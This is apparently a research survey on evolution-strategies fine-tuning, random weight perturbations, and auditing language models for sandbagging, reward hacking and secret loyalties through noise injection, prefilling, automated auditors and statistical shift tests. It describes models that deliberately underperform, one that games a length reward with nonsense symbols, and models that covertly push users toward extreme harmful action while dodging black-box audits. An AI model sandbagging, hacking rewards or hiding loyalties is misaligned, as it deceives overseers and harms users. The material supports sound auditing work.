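The ES scores vary little between studies, except on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the GRPO scores range from 10 to 51 on the same 8-billion-weight model. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how well each team got GRPO to work. The studies also differ in their test questions and compute budgets, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* and *Neural Thickets* share a researcher, Yulu Gan. ES seem easier to get working on this task, but it's unclear whether they beat a well-tuned GRPO.

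Measuring accuracy with one answer per question may also miss a difference between the methods. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with ES score higher than those trained with GRPO on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, and ES narrowed it less.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES are less prone to reward hacking, or raising the score in a way the trainer didn't intend. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write a few nonsensical symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained with ES never did this in their runs, even without a penalty. They argue that ES favour weights whose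 neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one exact setting gains little. This is plausible, but ES could still favour a trick that works across a wide range of weights. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

### Forgetting and the distance the weights move

Abdi and colleagues tested forgetting by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

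Abdi and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the originals. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. GRPO changed about 95% of the weights by less than 0.000001, while ES changed nearly all of them by more than that. Some of GRPO's sparsity may come from 16-bit rounding. Abdi and colleagues conclude that the large, dense updates cause the forgetting. That is reasonable, but they measured forgetting with one model, one training task and one test of earlier ability.

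Hoy and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. When they trained a fresh model on each task for 300 steps, ES beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. When they trained one model on the tasks in sequence, 300 ES steps per task badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, so they reduced the number to 100. The table shows the model after all four tasks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

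| Measurement | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in MMLU score | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Change in IFEval score | +2.2 | −1.3 |
| Distance from the original weights | 173 | 1.84 |
| Weights that changed by at most 0.00001 | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Average stable rank of the change | 1,078 | 103 |

The stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix's change uses. The MMLU loss is probably real because that test has about 14,000 questions, but IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so changes in its scores could easily be due to chance. Hoy and colleagues switched off GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, so it can't explain why GRPO caused less forgetting.

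The distance that ES travel is almost entirely a random walk. The squares of the normalised scores add up to N, so each step changes a typical weight by about α/√N. Over d weights and T steps, the random changes give a total distance of

α√(dT/N)

Hoy and colleagues derive this formula and find that it fits their measurements closely. For their run, with d = 4 billion, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so random scores would move the weights just as far.

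By contrast, one step moves the weights on average by at most α in the direction that raises the score, which adds up to at most 0.075 of the 87 after 100 steps. If P is the total useful movement and C = NT is the total number of scored copies, the random drift is at least P√(d/C). Halving the drift for the same progress therefore takes four times as many scored copies, whether the trainer uses larger populations or smaller steps.

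Like MeZO's sideways movement, drift in flat directions does little harm to performance on the trained task. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the two trained models. The two sets of weights seem to lie in one broad region of good solutions, although ES and GRPO moved the original model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

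The random movement still changes behaviour on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 nats with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. (The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change.) Across three random seeds, the average shift on the other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, but the ES figure varied widely between seeds. Qiu and colleagues had found smaller shifts with ES than with GRPO, but they measured them only on the conciseness task used for training.

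The distance a model's weights move during fine-tuning is, by itself, a poor measure of the harm to its general abilities. ES ended 94 times as far from the original weights as GRPO and lost 3.7 points on MMLU. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model equal distances along the two directions, the GRPO direction damaged general abilities faster, because it consists mainly of changes that affect behaviour, while most of the ES direction has little effect on anything.

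### The effect on earlier safety training

ES fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even if the task has nothing to do with safety. Copies that lose their ability to reason get low scores on Countdown, so scoring helps preserve the abilities the task requires. Refusing dangerous requests doesn't affect the score, so scoring does nothing to preserve refusals.

Robustness experiments by Liu, Wu and colleagues showed that random noise in the weights can damage refusals. The ES run on Qwen3-4B changed a typical weight by 0.0027 over its 400 steps, nearly twice the noise of 0.0015 used to create each copy. Whether a change of that size would weaken refusals depends on the model and on how its safety training works.

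Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how this kind of fine-tuning affects refusals. The forgetting experiments above tested everyday inference, general knowledge and instruction following, but not this. A direct test would fine-tune a safety-trained model on Countdown and compare its harmful answers before and after. It should also include a copy of the original model whose weights are moved the same distance in a random direction. If that copy lost as many refusals, random drift would be the likely cause, and a trainer could reduce the damage by stopping earlier or using more perturbed copies.

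ES can also strengthen safety when the score rewards it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) introduces ESPG, which uses ES to restore models' safe behaviour after further training in reasoning. ESPG scores 30 perturbed copies on refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and it limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. If every copy answers a prompt unsafely, there is no useful difference between their scores, so during training ESPG adds a system prompt that encourages safe answers.

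### Random guesses near a pretrained model

If most of an ES update is random, it is natural to ask how often a purely random change improves a model. Gan and Isola define the solution density as the probability that random noise raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, and each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They used σ = 0.005 and tried 1,000 perturbations of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

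The density rose steadily with model size for several values of m. In a related test of 500 perturbations per model, none of the perturbed versions of the smallest model matched its original accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the largest model, 64% did at least as well as the original. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

Some of this rise may occur because larger models are less sensitive to the same amount of noise. A perturbation that hardly changes a model has a good chance of matching its original score, while noise that breaks a small model can't improve it. But this doesn't fully explain why large models also have more perturbations that raise accuracy by a clear margin.

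Most of the helpful perturbations were specialists. Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. Perturbations that did best on one task often did worse on others. They measured this specialisation by ranking the perturbations on each task and computing one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This measure rose with model size. However, noisy scores also lower the correlations, so a high value alone doesn't prove that helping one task harms another.

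Their algorithm, RandOpt, uses these perturbations without any training steps. It has three stages:

1. Guess: make 5,000 perturbed copies of the model, using noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.
2. Select: score every copy on 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. Vote: give each new question to all 50 copies and return their most common answer.

Each copy can be scored independently, so a trainer with enough hardware can score them all at once. On 200 GPUs, a search with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model took 3.2 minutes. Using the result takes a lot of compute because every question requires 50 answers. Gan and Isola reduced the compute by training a single model on the selected copies' answers, which kept most of the gain on GSM8K but required gradient training.

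Voting helps other methods too, so a fair comparison should allow for it. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 |
| Original model with voting | 12.8 | 82.5 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 |
| ES | 55.6 | 85.8 |
| RandOpt, which includes voting | 58.4 | 87.1 |
| ES with voting | 61.9 | 87.9 |

RandOpt beats evolution strategies (ES) when ES gives a single answer, but loses slightly when ES also uses voting. It does worse on some other tasks, such as chemistry questions, where the same model scored 42.3 with RandOpt and 52.9 with ES. Randomly guessing weight changes also fails for networks without pretraining and does little for very small models.

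About three fifths of RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K came from fixing the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. Gan and Isola examined which answers improved under a strict checker that rejects a correct number in the wrong format. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong format, and RandOpt fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the original number was wrong and RandOpt corrected it. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain on this test.

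Gan and Isola also consider whether the noise might just be undoing sandbagging, an idea behind the noise tests in the next section. They think it isn't, partly because RandOpt also improved OLMo3-7B, a base model whose open training data and methods show no sign of deliberate sandbagging.

### Selection bias and retesting

When the best of many perturbations are selected by their scores, those scores overstate how good they are. Suppose 300 perturbed models all have a true accuracy of 50%, the same as the original, and each is tested on 32 questions, with every answer independently right or wrong. The best model will typically score about 75%, and the best 20 will average about 67%. These scores would suggest gains of about 25 and 17 points, even though true accuracy did not improve. On new questions, the same 20 models would average about 50%.

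This selection bias depends on both the number of questions, which reduces it, and the number of perturbations, which increases it. With 200 questions and 5,000 useless perturbations, the best would still seem about 13 points better than the original model. RandOpt's published accuracies avoid this bias because Gan and Isola measured them on questions not used for selection. For the same reason, an auditor who searches for the perturbation that most changes a model's behaviour needs to retest it on new prompts.

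Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, retested the winners of such a search on 18 language models. For each noise scale, they drew 300 perturbations, scored them on 32 questions, and retested the best 20 on another 64. They counted a perturbation as an expert if the perturbed model gained at least 10 points on the new questions and still wrote fluently. They matched the noise scales to each model by how much the noise changed its hidden states, and chose the best scale using other random seeds.

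On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. The expert fraction (the share of the best 20 perturbations that passed the retest) averaged 0.20. It was 0.87 for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but at most 0.03 for ten of the models.

A retest removes selection bias but still has ordinary sampling error. A perturbation whose true accuracy is 50%, the same as the original model's, has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 10 points higher on 64 new questions. The very low expert fractions could therefore be luck, but fractions such as 0.87 could not. The expert fraction also differs from the solution density because it covers only the 20 perturbations that scored best on the first test. Four experts among those 20 would be 1.3% of all 300 perturbations, plus any experts that the first test missed.

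The search did much worse on nine specific behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate or copying the input. The average expert fraction was 0.013, and the search found an expert in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, none of them for French or the pirate style. High densities on mathematics benchmarks are therefore little reason to expect random noise to bring out a particular behaviour.

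### Why helpful perturbations might be common

Gröger and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add. They call these abilities its potentiality and think fine-tuning mostly pushes the model into a state where it uses one of them. A random perturbation becomes an expert when it pushes the model into such a state.

Their first evidence comes from LoRA adapters. They measured how each adapter changed a model's activations on many inputs, then split that change into its average over the inputs and a remainder that varied from input to input. Across 17 tasks, the average alone preserved 85% of the adapter's gain and the remainder alone preserved 61%, so on many tasks either part was enough for most of the gain.

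They then trained a much simpler adapter, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at each layer. Over the same tasks and 18 models, this shift adapter reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. Because the shift is the same for every input, the adapter relies on the original model to distinguish between inputs. In a test with six artificial rules, such as classifying a list by how many words it contained, a shift adapter learned a rule only when a linear readout could already recover the answer from the original model's hidden states.

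To explain why random search finds experts, Gröger and colleagues measured how precisely a shift has to be set. For the nine behaviours, a shift typically kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained size, or rotated by up to 50 degrees. Some behaviours tolerated much larger changes than others, and random search should find shifts for those behaviours more easily. As expected, it found experts for 17% of the model and behaviour combinations in the quarter with the widest tolerance, and for none in the quarter with the narrowest.

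This pattern fits the account but is based on only 12 successes. The trained shift also tended to produce behaviours with a wide tolerance most reliably, so these behaviours may be easier to produce by any method.

The direct comparison on GSM8K is also mixed. Gröger and colleagues compared 328 experts with a trained shift adapter and conclude that both reach the same state. The experts solved many of the same new problems as the adapter, but the typical cosine between their changes to the hidden states and the adapter's was 0.23, an angle of about 77 degrees. This similarity is well above chance, but the angle is well outside the 50 degrees within which a shift kept half its effect on the nine behaviours. A shift adapter trained on an expert's answers recovered 48% of the expert's improvement, so something other than a constant shift may account for much of the rest.

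Gan and Isola suggest that the variety of the training data also matters. They trained small networks to continue simple curves and then perturbed the weights. Perturbing an untrained network produced no useful continuations. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, different perturbations continued the same curve in different ways, and some fitted it much better than the original network did. Large language models learn from far more varied data, which may be why random changes so often improve their performance on some task.

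## Adding noise to weights to expose hidden behaviour

A sandbagging model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. An auditor who can change the weights can look for sandbagging by adding random noise to them and repeating the test. Noise usually makes a model worse, so a higher score may mean the noise disrupted whatever was holding the model back. The method needs only forward passes and questions with known answers. It worked well in its first tests, but scores rose much less in later tests on models trained to underperform, and ordinary models can also improve with noise.

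### The noise sweep

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, introduced the method for detecting sandbagging. It goes as follows:

1. Run the test on the unchanged model and record its accuracy, b.
2. Choose a range of noise scales σ. Tice and colleagues went up to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because their models became incoherent above that.
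3. At each scale, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and run the same test.
4. Repeat the sweep with new random noise, for five sweeps in total.
5. Take the highest accuracy from any noisy copy, m, and calculate the improvement ratio m/b.

If a model scores 40% without noise and its best noisy copy scores 60%, its improvement ratio is 1.5. If a model already performs as well as it can, its accuracy should mostly fall as the noise grows, so its ratio should stay close to 1.

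In some experiments, the researchers put the noise in rank-8 LoRA adapters, which existing software can run faster. Either way, the auditor needs permission to change the weights but doesn't have to see their values. A developer could therefore run the sweep on its own machines with seeds that an outside auditor chose.

The method assumes that a model's suppression of an ability is more fragile than the ability itself. Pretraining builds the ability from a huge amount of text, and the ability probably depends on many partly redundant weights. The suppression may come from one instruction or a short fine-tuning run. It also requires the model to recognise the test and give a wrong answer instead of the right one. Moderate noise might disrupt these extra steps before it damages the ability. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for harder tests, such as software engineering,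 because the abilities they require may themselves be fragile.

### The first results

Tice and colleagues studied three kinds of sandbagging. In the simplest, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They also used password-locked models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Finally, they asked Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, to do its best on arithmetic, but showed it a note from its developers saying they would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%.

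The table gives some of the improvement ratios. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio without sandbagging | Ratio with sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | Prompt | 1.06 | 1.45 |
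| Phi-3-small | WMDP | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Mistral Large answered two thirds of 30 questions correctly without noise, while two noisy copies answered all 30 correctly. Luck can't plausibly explain this, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each question would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts. The original model's written reasoning often mentioned the threshold in the note, but the reasoning of those two copies did not. However, this sandbagging was easy to disrupt, since removing a phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored the model's performance.

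The largest ratio in the table, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is harder to interpret. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Random guesses on four-option questions are right 25% of the time, so noise that only made the model guess at random could produce a ratio above 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. An auditor should check that the noisy copy scores well above chance.

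Some of the smaller ratios are close to those of honest models. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.18 when sandbagging on WMDP and 1.14 on GSM8K when it was not sandbagging. Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone. On models left out of its training, it was right 96% of the time with five sweeps and 85% with one.

### Later tests on locked models

In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), Fabien Roger added noise to activations instead of weights. He told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer like a toddler who can't count. Noise helped a lot when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason first. Noise has mostly done worse on models trained to suppress behaviour than on models prompted to do so.

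Roger then tested a password-locked model on 32 problems from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. When the model always output its most probable token, noise didn't improve its score. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors improved it slightly. He also tried using noise to find correct answers for further training, but this never really helped. He calls the overall results "lukewarm".

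Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest in which one team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The researchers tested weight noise only after the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so these tests were easier than a real audit.

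They first checked their version of the method on models they had prompted to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but smaller than the spreads, which were 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

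The ratios are small partly because the models underperformed only slightly on some tasks without the password. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. Its best ratio on that task was about 1.25, so noise could apparently recover the missing performance, but such a small rise is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

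Noise also improved the same models when they had the password. Taylor and colleagues compared each ratio with how far the model's accuracy had fallen below the original Llama model's, and found a correlation of 0.74. The trend was similar with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to reveal underperformance whether or not anyone intended it. Oak, for example, improved on two tasks where the researchers had not meant it to sandbag, probably because fine-tuning had accidentally made it worse at them. Gradient training on a single correct demonstration worked better than noise, restoring the full performance of both models.

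### Improvements in ordinary models

Tice and colleagues say that a rise in performance after adding noise is distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without a comparison to a clean model. This would be useful because an auditor often has no version of the model known to be clean. But selection bias alone will often make the best of several hundred noisy copies look better than the original.

Suppose noise changes whether the model is right on ten of 100 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The score then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The best of 500 independent copies would typically score almost ten points above the original, so a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a ratio of about 1.16. The noise in a real sweep also damages many copies, which makes the effect smaller, but an auditor still can't assume that a clean model's ratio will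 be 1.

Some ordinary models, especially large ones, also really improve when noise is added. Gan and Isola saw this at a noise level halfway along the 2024 range, and part of the benefit came from better formatting. Under strict grading, fixing a formatting problem could therefore look like revealing a hidden ability. A retest on new questions can show that an improvement is real, but not that the model was sandbagging.

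The gains may not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the model frozen and added random numbers to its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. Each copy of the model had its own random numbers, which stayed the same throughout an answer. Taking a vote among the copies that did best on validation questions recovered the gains from weight noise. According to the paper, this doesn't rule out useful structure near a model's weights. But it means that improvement from weight noise is weak evidence that something in the weights was suppressing an ability.

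### Controls for a noise test

A convincing noise test needs matched control models. The best controls start from the same base model and go through similar fine-tuning that doesn't teach the suspected behaviour. The base model alone isn't enough, because harmless fine-tuning can also make a model underperform. The auditor should use the same questions and the same number of noisy copies for every model, since trying more copies raises the best score.

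The same σ may disturb one model much more than another, so the auditor can choose noise scales that change each model's output probabilities by the same amount on unrelated text. It is also useful to compare the noisy copies with a second set that has noise only in the logits. If the second set improves just as much, the model may still be hiding an ability, because the right answer may have been its second choice. But the auditor could probably have found that answer from the token probabilities without changing the weights.

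The auditor also needs a threshold fixed in advance. If the suspect model is no different from its n controls, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the highest ratio. Flagging any model that has a higher ratio than all three of its controls therefore gives a 25% false positive rate. A 5% rate requires 19 controls, and a 1% rate requires 99. The auditor should also choose the tasks and the grader beforehand. With a 5% false positive rate on each of five independent tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

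Finally, the auditor needs to **retest the best copies** of both the suspect model and its controls on new questions, then compare the gains that remain. A rise from 60% to 70% is only 1.5 standard errors with 100 questions, but about 3 with 400, if we treat the two scores as independent. If the suspect model still gains much more than its controls, this is good evidence of unusual underperformance, but the auditor needs other evidence to show that it is deliberate.

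### Misleading comparisons with random directions

An auditor may also want to know whether a particular direction controls a behaviour. The usual test compares it with random directions of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied how much such comparisons can prove for changes to activations, and the same question arises for changes to weights.

They started with a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They computed it by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of contrasting examples. They compared this direction with 960 control directions of three kinds. Because directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, they scaled every direction to change the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

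The intended direction raised the score for truthful answers by 4.23, more than any of the 320 fully random directions. But the random directions also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the intended direction's effect. Comparing only with the unchanged model would have overstated how much of the increase was specific to the intended direction, because almost any disturbance of that size could produce part of it.

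Having a larger effect than random directions also doesn't show that the intended direction is uniquely important. The random directions were nearly perpendicular to it, and their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Control directions with a cosine of about 0.30 produced 73% of the intended direction's effect, and those with a cosine of 0.49 produced 85%. Many directions that only partly resemble the intended one would therefore also have a larger effect than random directions.

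Luo and colleagues also ran a control in which they randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The reversals are meant to remove the contrast between the two kinds of example, but a quarter of the 320 resulting directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the intended one. Four had a larger effect than the intended direction, and all four had cosines above 0.8. The intended direction failed the planned significance test against these controls, but because some of them were so similar to it, the result is only weak evidence about how it compares with unrelated directions.

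Using more pairs would not necessarily help. If u is a unit vector along the average difference and dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the cosines have a standard deviation of roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out. For this direction, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, so an auditor can spot the problem without running the model.

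These measurements come from one behaviour and one layer of one model, and the researchers analysed the cosines after seeing the main results. But the problem with random directions should be worse in weight space, where their cosines with any chosen direction are far smaller, so even a direction loosely related to the behaviour could easily outperform them. To test whether the weight change from fine-tuning carries a hidden behaviour, an auditor should also compare it with weight changes from harmless fine-tuning of the same base model.

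### What a null result rules out

Suppose an auditor makes 300 copies of a model, adds random noise with σ = 0.005 to the weights of each, and finds that none improves enough to count as a hit. By the zero-count bound, hits make up less than about 1% of perturbations from that noise distribution, with 95% confidence. If the test detects only 80% of hits, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

The bound doesn't apply to other noise scales. If the auditor instead divides the 300 copies among ten scales, the bound for each scale is 9.5%, because each has only 30 copies. The 2024 method tries only five copies per scale, which gives a bound of 45%. Nearby scales probably have similar effects, so the auditor could pool the 50 copies from ten of them and get a bound of 5.8% for noise drawn from that range. Noise in rank-8 adapters has a different distribution from noise added to every weight independently,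 so a null result with one doesn't give a bound for the other.

A null result also provides almost no evidence about rare, structured directions. Suppose that moving the weights a distance of 1 back along the fine-tuning direction would reveal the hidden ability. This distance is realistic, since the GRPO run on Qwen3-4B described earlier moved the weights by 1.84. Noise moves the weights along any one direction by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, however many weights the model has. With σ = 0.005, a move of 1 is 200 standard deviations, so noise almost certainly won't produce it. In a 7-billion-weight model, the noise moves the weights about 418 in total, but almost all of this is in other directions. Noise can therefore expose sandbagging by disrupting it, but is extremely unlikely to reverse the training that caused it. An auditor with the original weights could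 test the fine-tuning direction in one run.

A trained direction can also work better than random noise. A commenter on Roger's post reported using a training algorithm to find a vector that raised a password-locked DeepSeek model's score on MATH from 3% to 23%. Roger's random noise had produced at most a small improvement on a password-locked maths model.

Before taking reassurance from a null result, an auditor should find out how often the method detects known sandbagging. Luo and colleagues recommend a similar check for activation directions. For weight noise, the auditor could run the same sweep on model organisms with several kinds of trained suppression. The estimates above for Cedar and Oak suggest that the method would miss about 40% of sandbagged tasks and correctly clear about 64% of the others. If an auditor initially put the chance of sandbagging on a task at 10%, a ratio below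 the threshold should lower it only to about 6.5%.

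## Auditing through prompts and token probabilities

An auditor who cannot change a model's weights can still choose its prompts. With access to token probabilities, they can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base and find changes too small to notice in sampled text. The main weakness of both methods is that they can miss a behaviour that depends on a condition none of the auditor's prompts creates.

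### Text-only techniques

The simplest technique is to ask the model whether it has a hidden aim. A model trained to conceal its aim will usually deny having one, so auditors also use techniques that make denial harder.

An auditor can write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. If the answer already starts with "My real goal is to", the model has to continue from there. It chooses each token to fit the text so far, so it may finish a sentence it would have refused to start. The auditor can also prefill a scratchpad, where the model seems to be planning its answer in private.

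Another technique is to leave out the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so that the model continues the text as if it were completing a document. Models mostly learn to conceal things while playing the assistant, and may be less likely to conceal them outside that role. The auditor can also write only the first message and let the model write both sides of the rest of the conversation. The model may then invent a user whose questions relate more closely to the hidden behaviour than the auditor's own.

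An ordinary chat window allows only direct questions. The other techniques need an interface that accepts a partly written answer or unformatted text, which many providers don't offer.

Automated auditors can hold long conversations at low cost. In Petri, an open-source tool, one language model gets instructions about what to look for, talks to the model under audit over many turns, and changes its approach as it goes. Another model then scores the transcripts.

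### An audit for secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried all of these techniques on models with a known secret loyalty. They used three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5% of those that didn't and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

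The researchers wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three answers to each prompt. They repeated this with prompts that reflected five levels of knowledge about the loyalty. The table gives the highest detection rate that any of the five techniques reached on any of the three models. Each combination had 30 answers.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
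| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |
| Both | 33% |

The 17% figure represents five of 30 answers to direct questions put to the 7-billion-weight model, with a 95% interval of 7% to 34%. When the politician was known, the five techniques together detected the loyalty in 3.3% to 6.0% of answers, depending on the model.

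Even these rates probably overstate how well the techniques work. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers then checked by hand every answer it flagged and found that about a third of the flags were wrong. Models often invent secret loyalties under this kind of questioning, and a real auditor, who doesn't know the true loyalty, could not discard the invented ones so easily.

Petri did no better at the first three levels. It held 20 conversations per model at each level, and none brought out the loyal behaviour. Given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, apparently because extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a weak model.

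The auditor therefore needs a comparison with other politicians. On the 7-billion-weight model, when the auditor knew both facts, the five text techniques found signs of loyalty in 18% of 50 answers about the right politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about each of four others. The intervals overlap, so this is moderate evidence. An auditor with no suspect could run the comparison for every plausible politician and condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive. Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations.

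### Prompt coverage

If none of 30 answers shows a behaviour, the zero-count bound puts its rate below 9.5%. These models misbehaved in about 70% of the conversations that met their condition for misbehaving. Both figures can be correct because almost none of the auditor's prompts created that condition.

Prompt coverage is the extent to which an auditor's prompts include the conditions under which a behaviour appears. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 meets the condition, and the model misbehaves in 70% of those. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor would need about 430,000 randomly sampled ordinary conversations, or three conversations written to meet the condition.

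Collecting more answers to the same prompts adds little coverage. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, 30 answers would count as only ten independent trials, and the bound would rise from 9.5% to 26%. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually write more prompts and sample fewer answers to each. They should also vary the prompts in ways that might matter to a hidden behaviour, such as the user's politics, employer, language and apparent intentions.

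An auditor who finds nothing should report which prompts they used. For the Qwen models, an auditor could defensibly report no hits in 30 answers to ten questions about loyalty, but a claim that the model misbehaves less than 10% of the time would be badly wrong for some users.

### Testing whether a new version behaves differently

A regulator that has approved one version of a model may want to know whether the provider has since changed the model's behaviour. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this that needs only text answers and a program that scores them, for example for toxicity.

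The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and sends each prompt to both versions. If b is the score of the old version's answer and b′ the score of the new version's, the program multiplies the money by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to learn which scores distinguish the two versions. Its output lies between −½ and ½, so the money never falls below zero.

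If the two versions produce the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs and however often they check it. Ordinary significance tests don't allow such repeated checking. Running a standard 5% test at 20 evenly spaced points as the data come in gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

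Suppose 5% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's are toxic, and φ is −0.3 for a toxic answer and 0.1 for any other. The money grows by 40% on the 9.5% of prompts where only the new version's answer is toxic, and shrinks by 40% on the 4.5% where only the old version's is. The money typically reaches 20 after about 330 prompts.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models after removing their safety training, and kept ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the changes within 2,000 prompts even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. They measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran this comparison only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is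 better evidence than the experiment.

The auditor can also tolerate small changes by dividing each multiplier by e^ε. The money then grows on average only if the distance between the two score distributions exceeds ε. If it does, the test is certain to raise the alarm eventually, provided the neural network learns to recognise the change fast enough.

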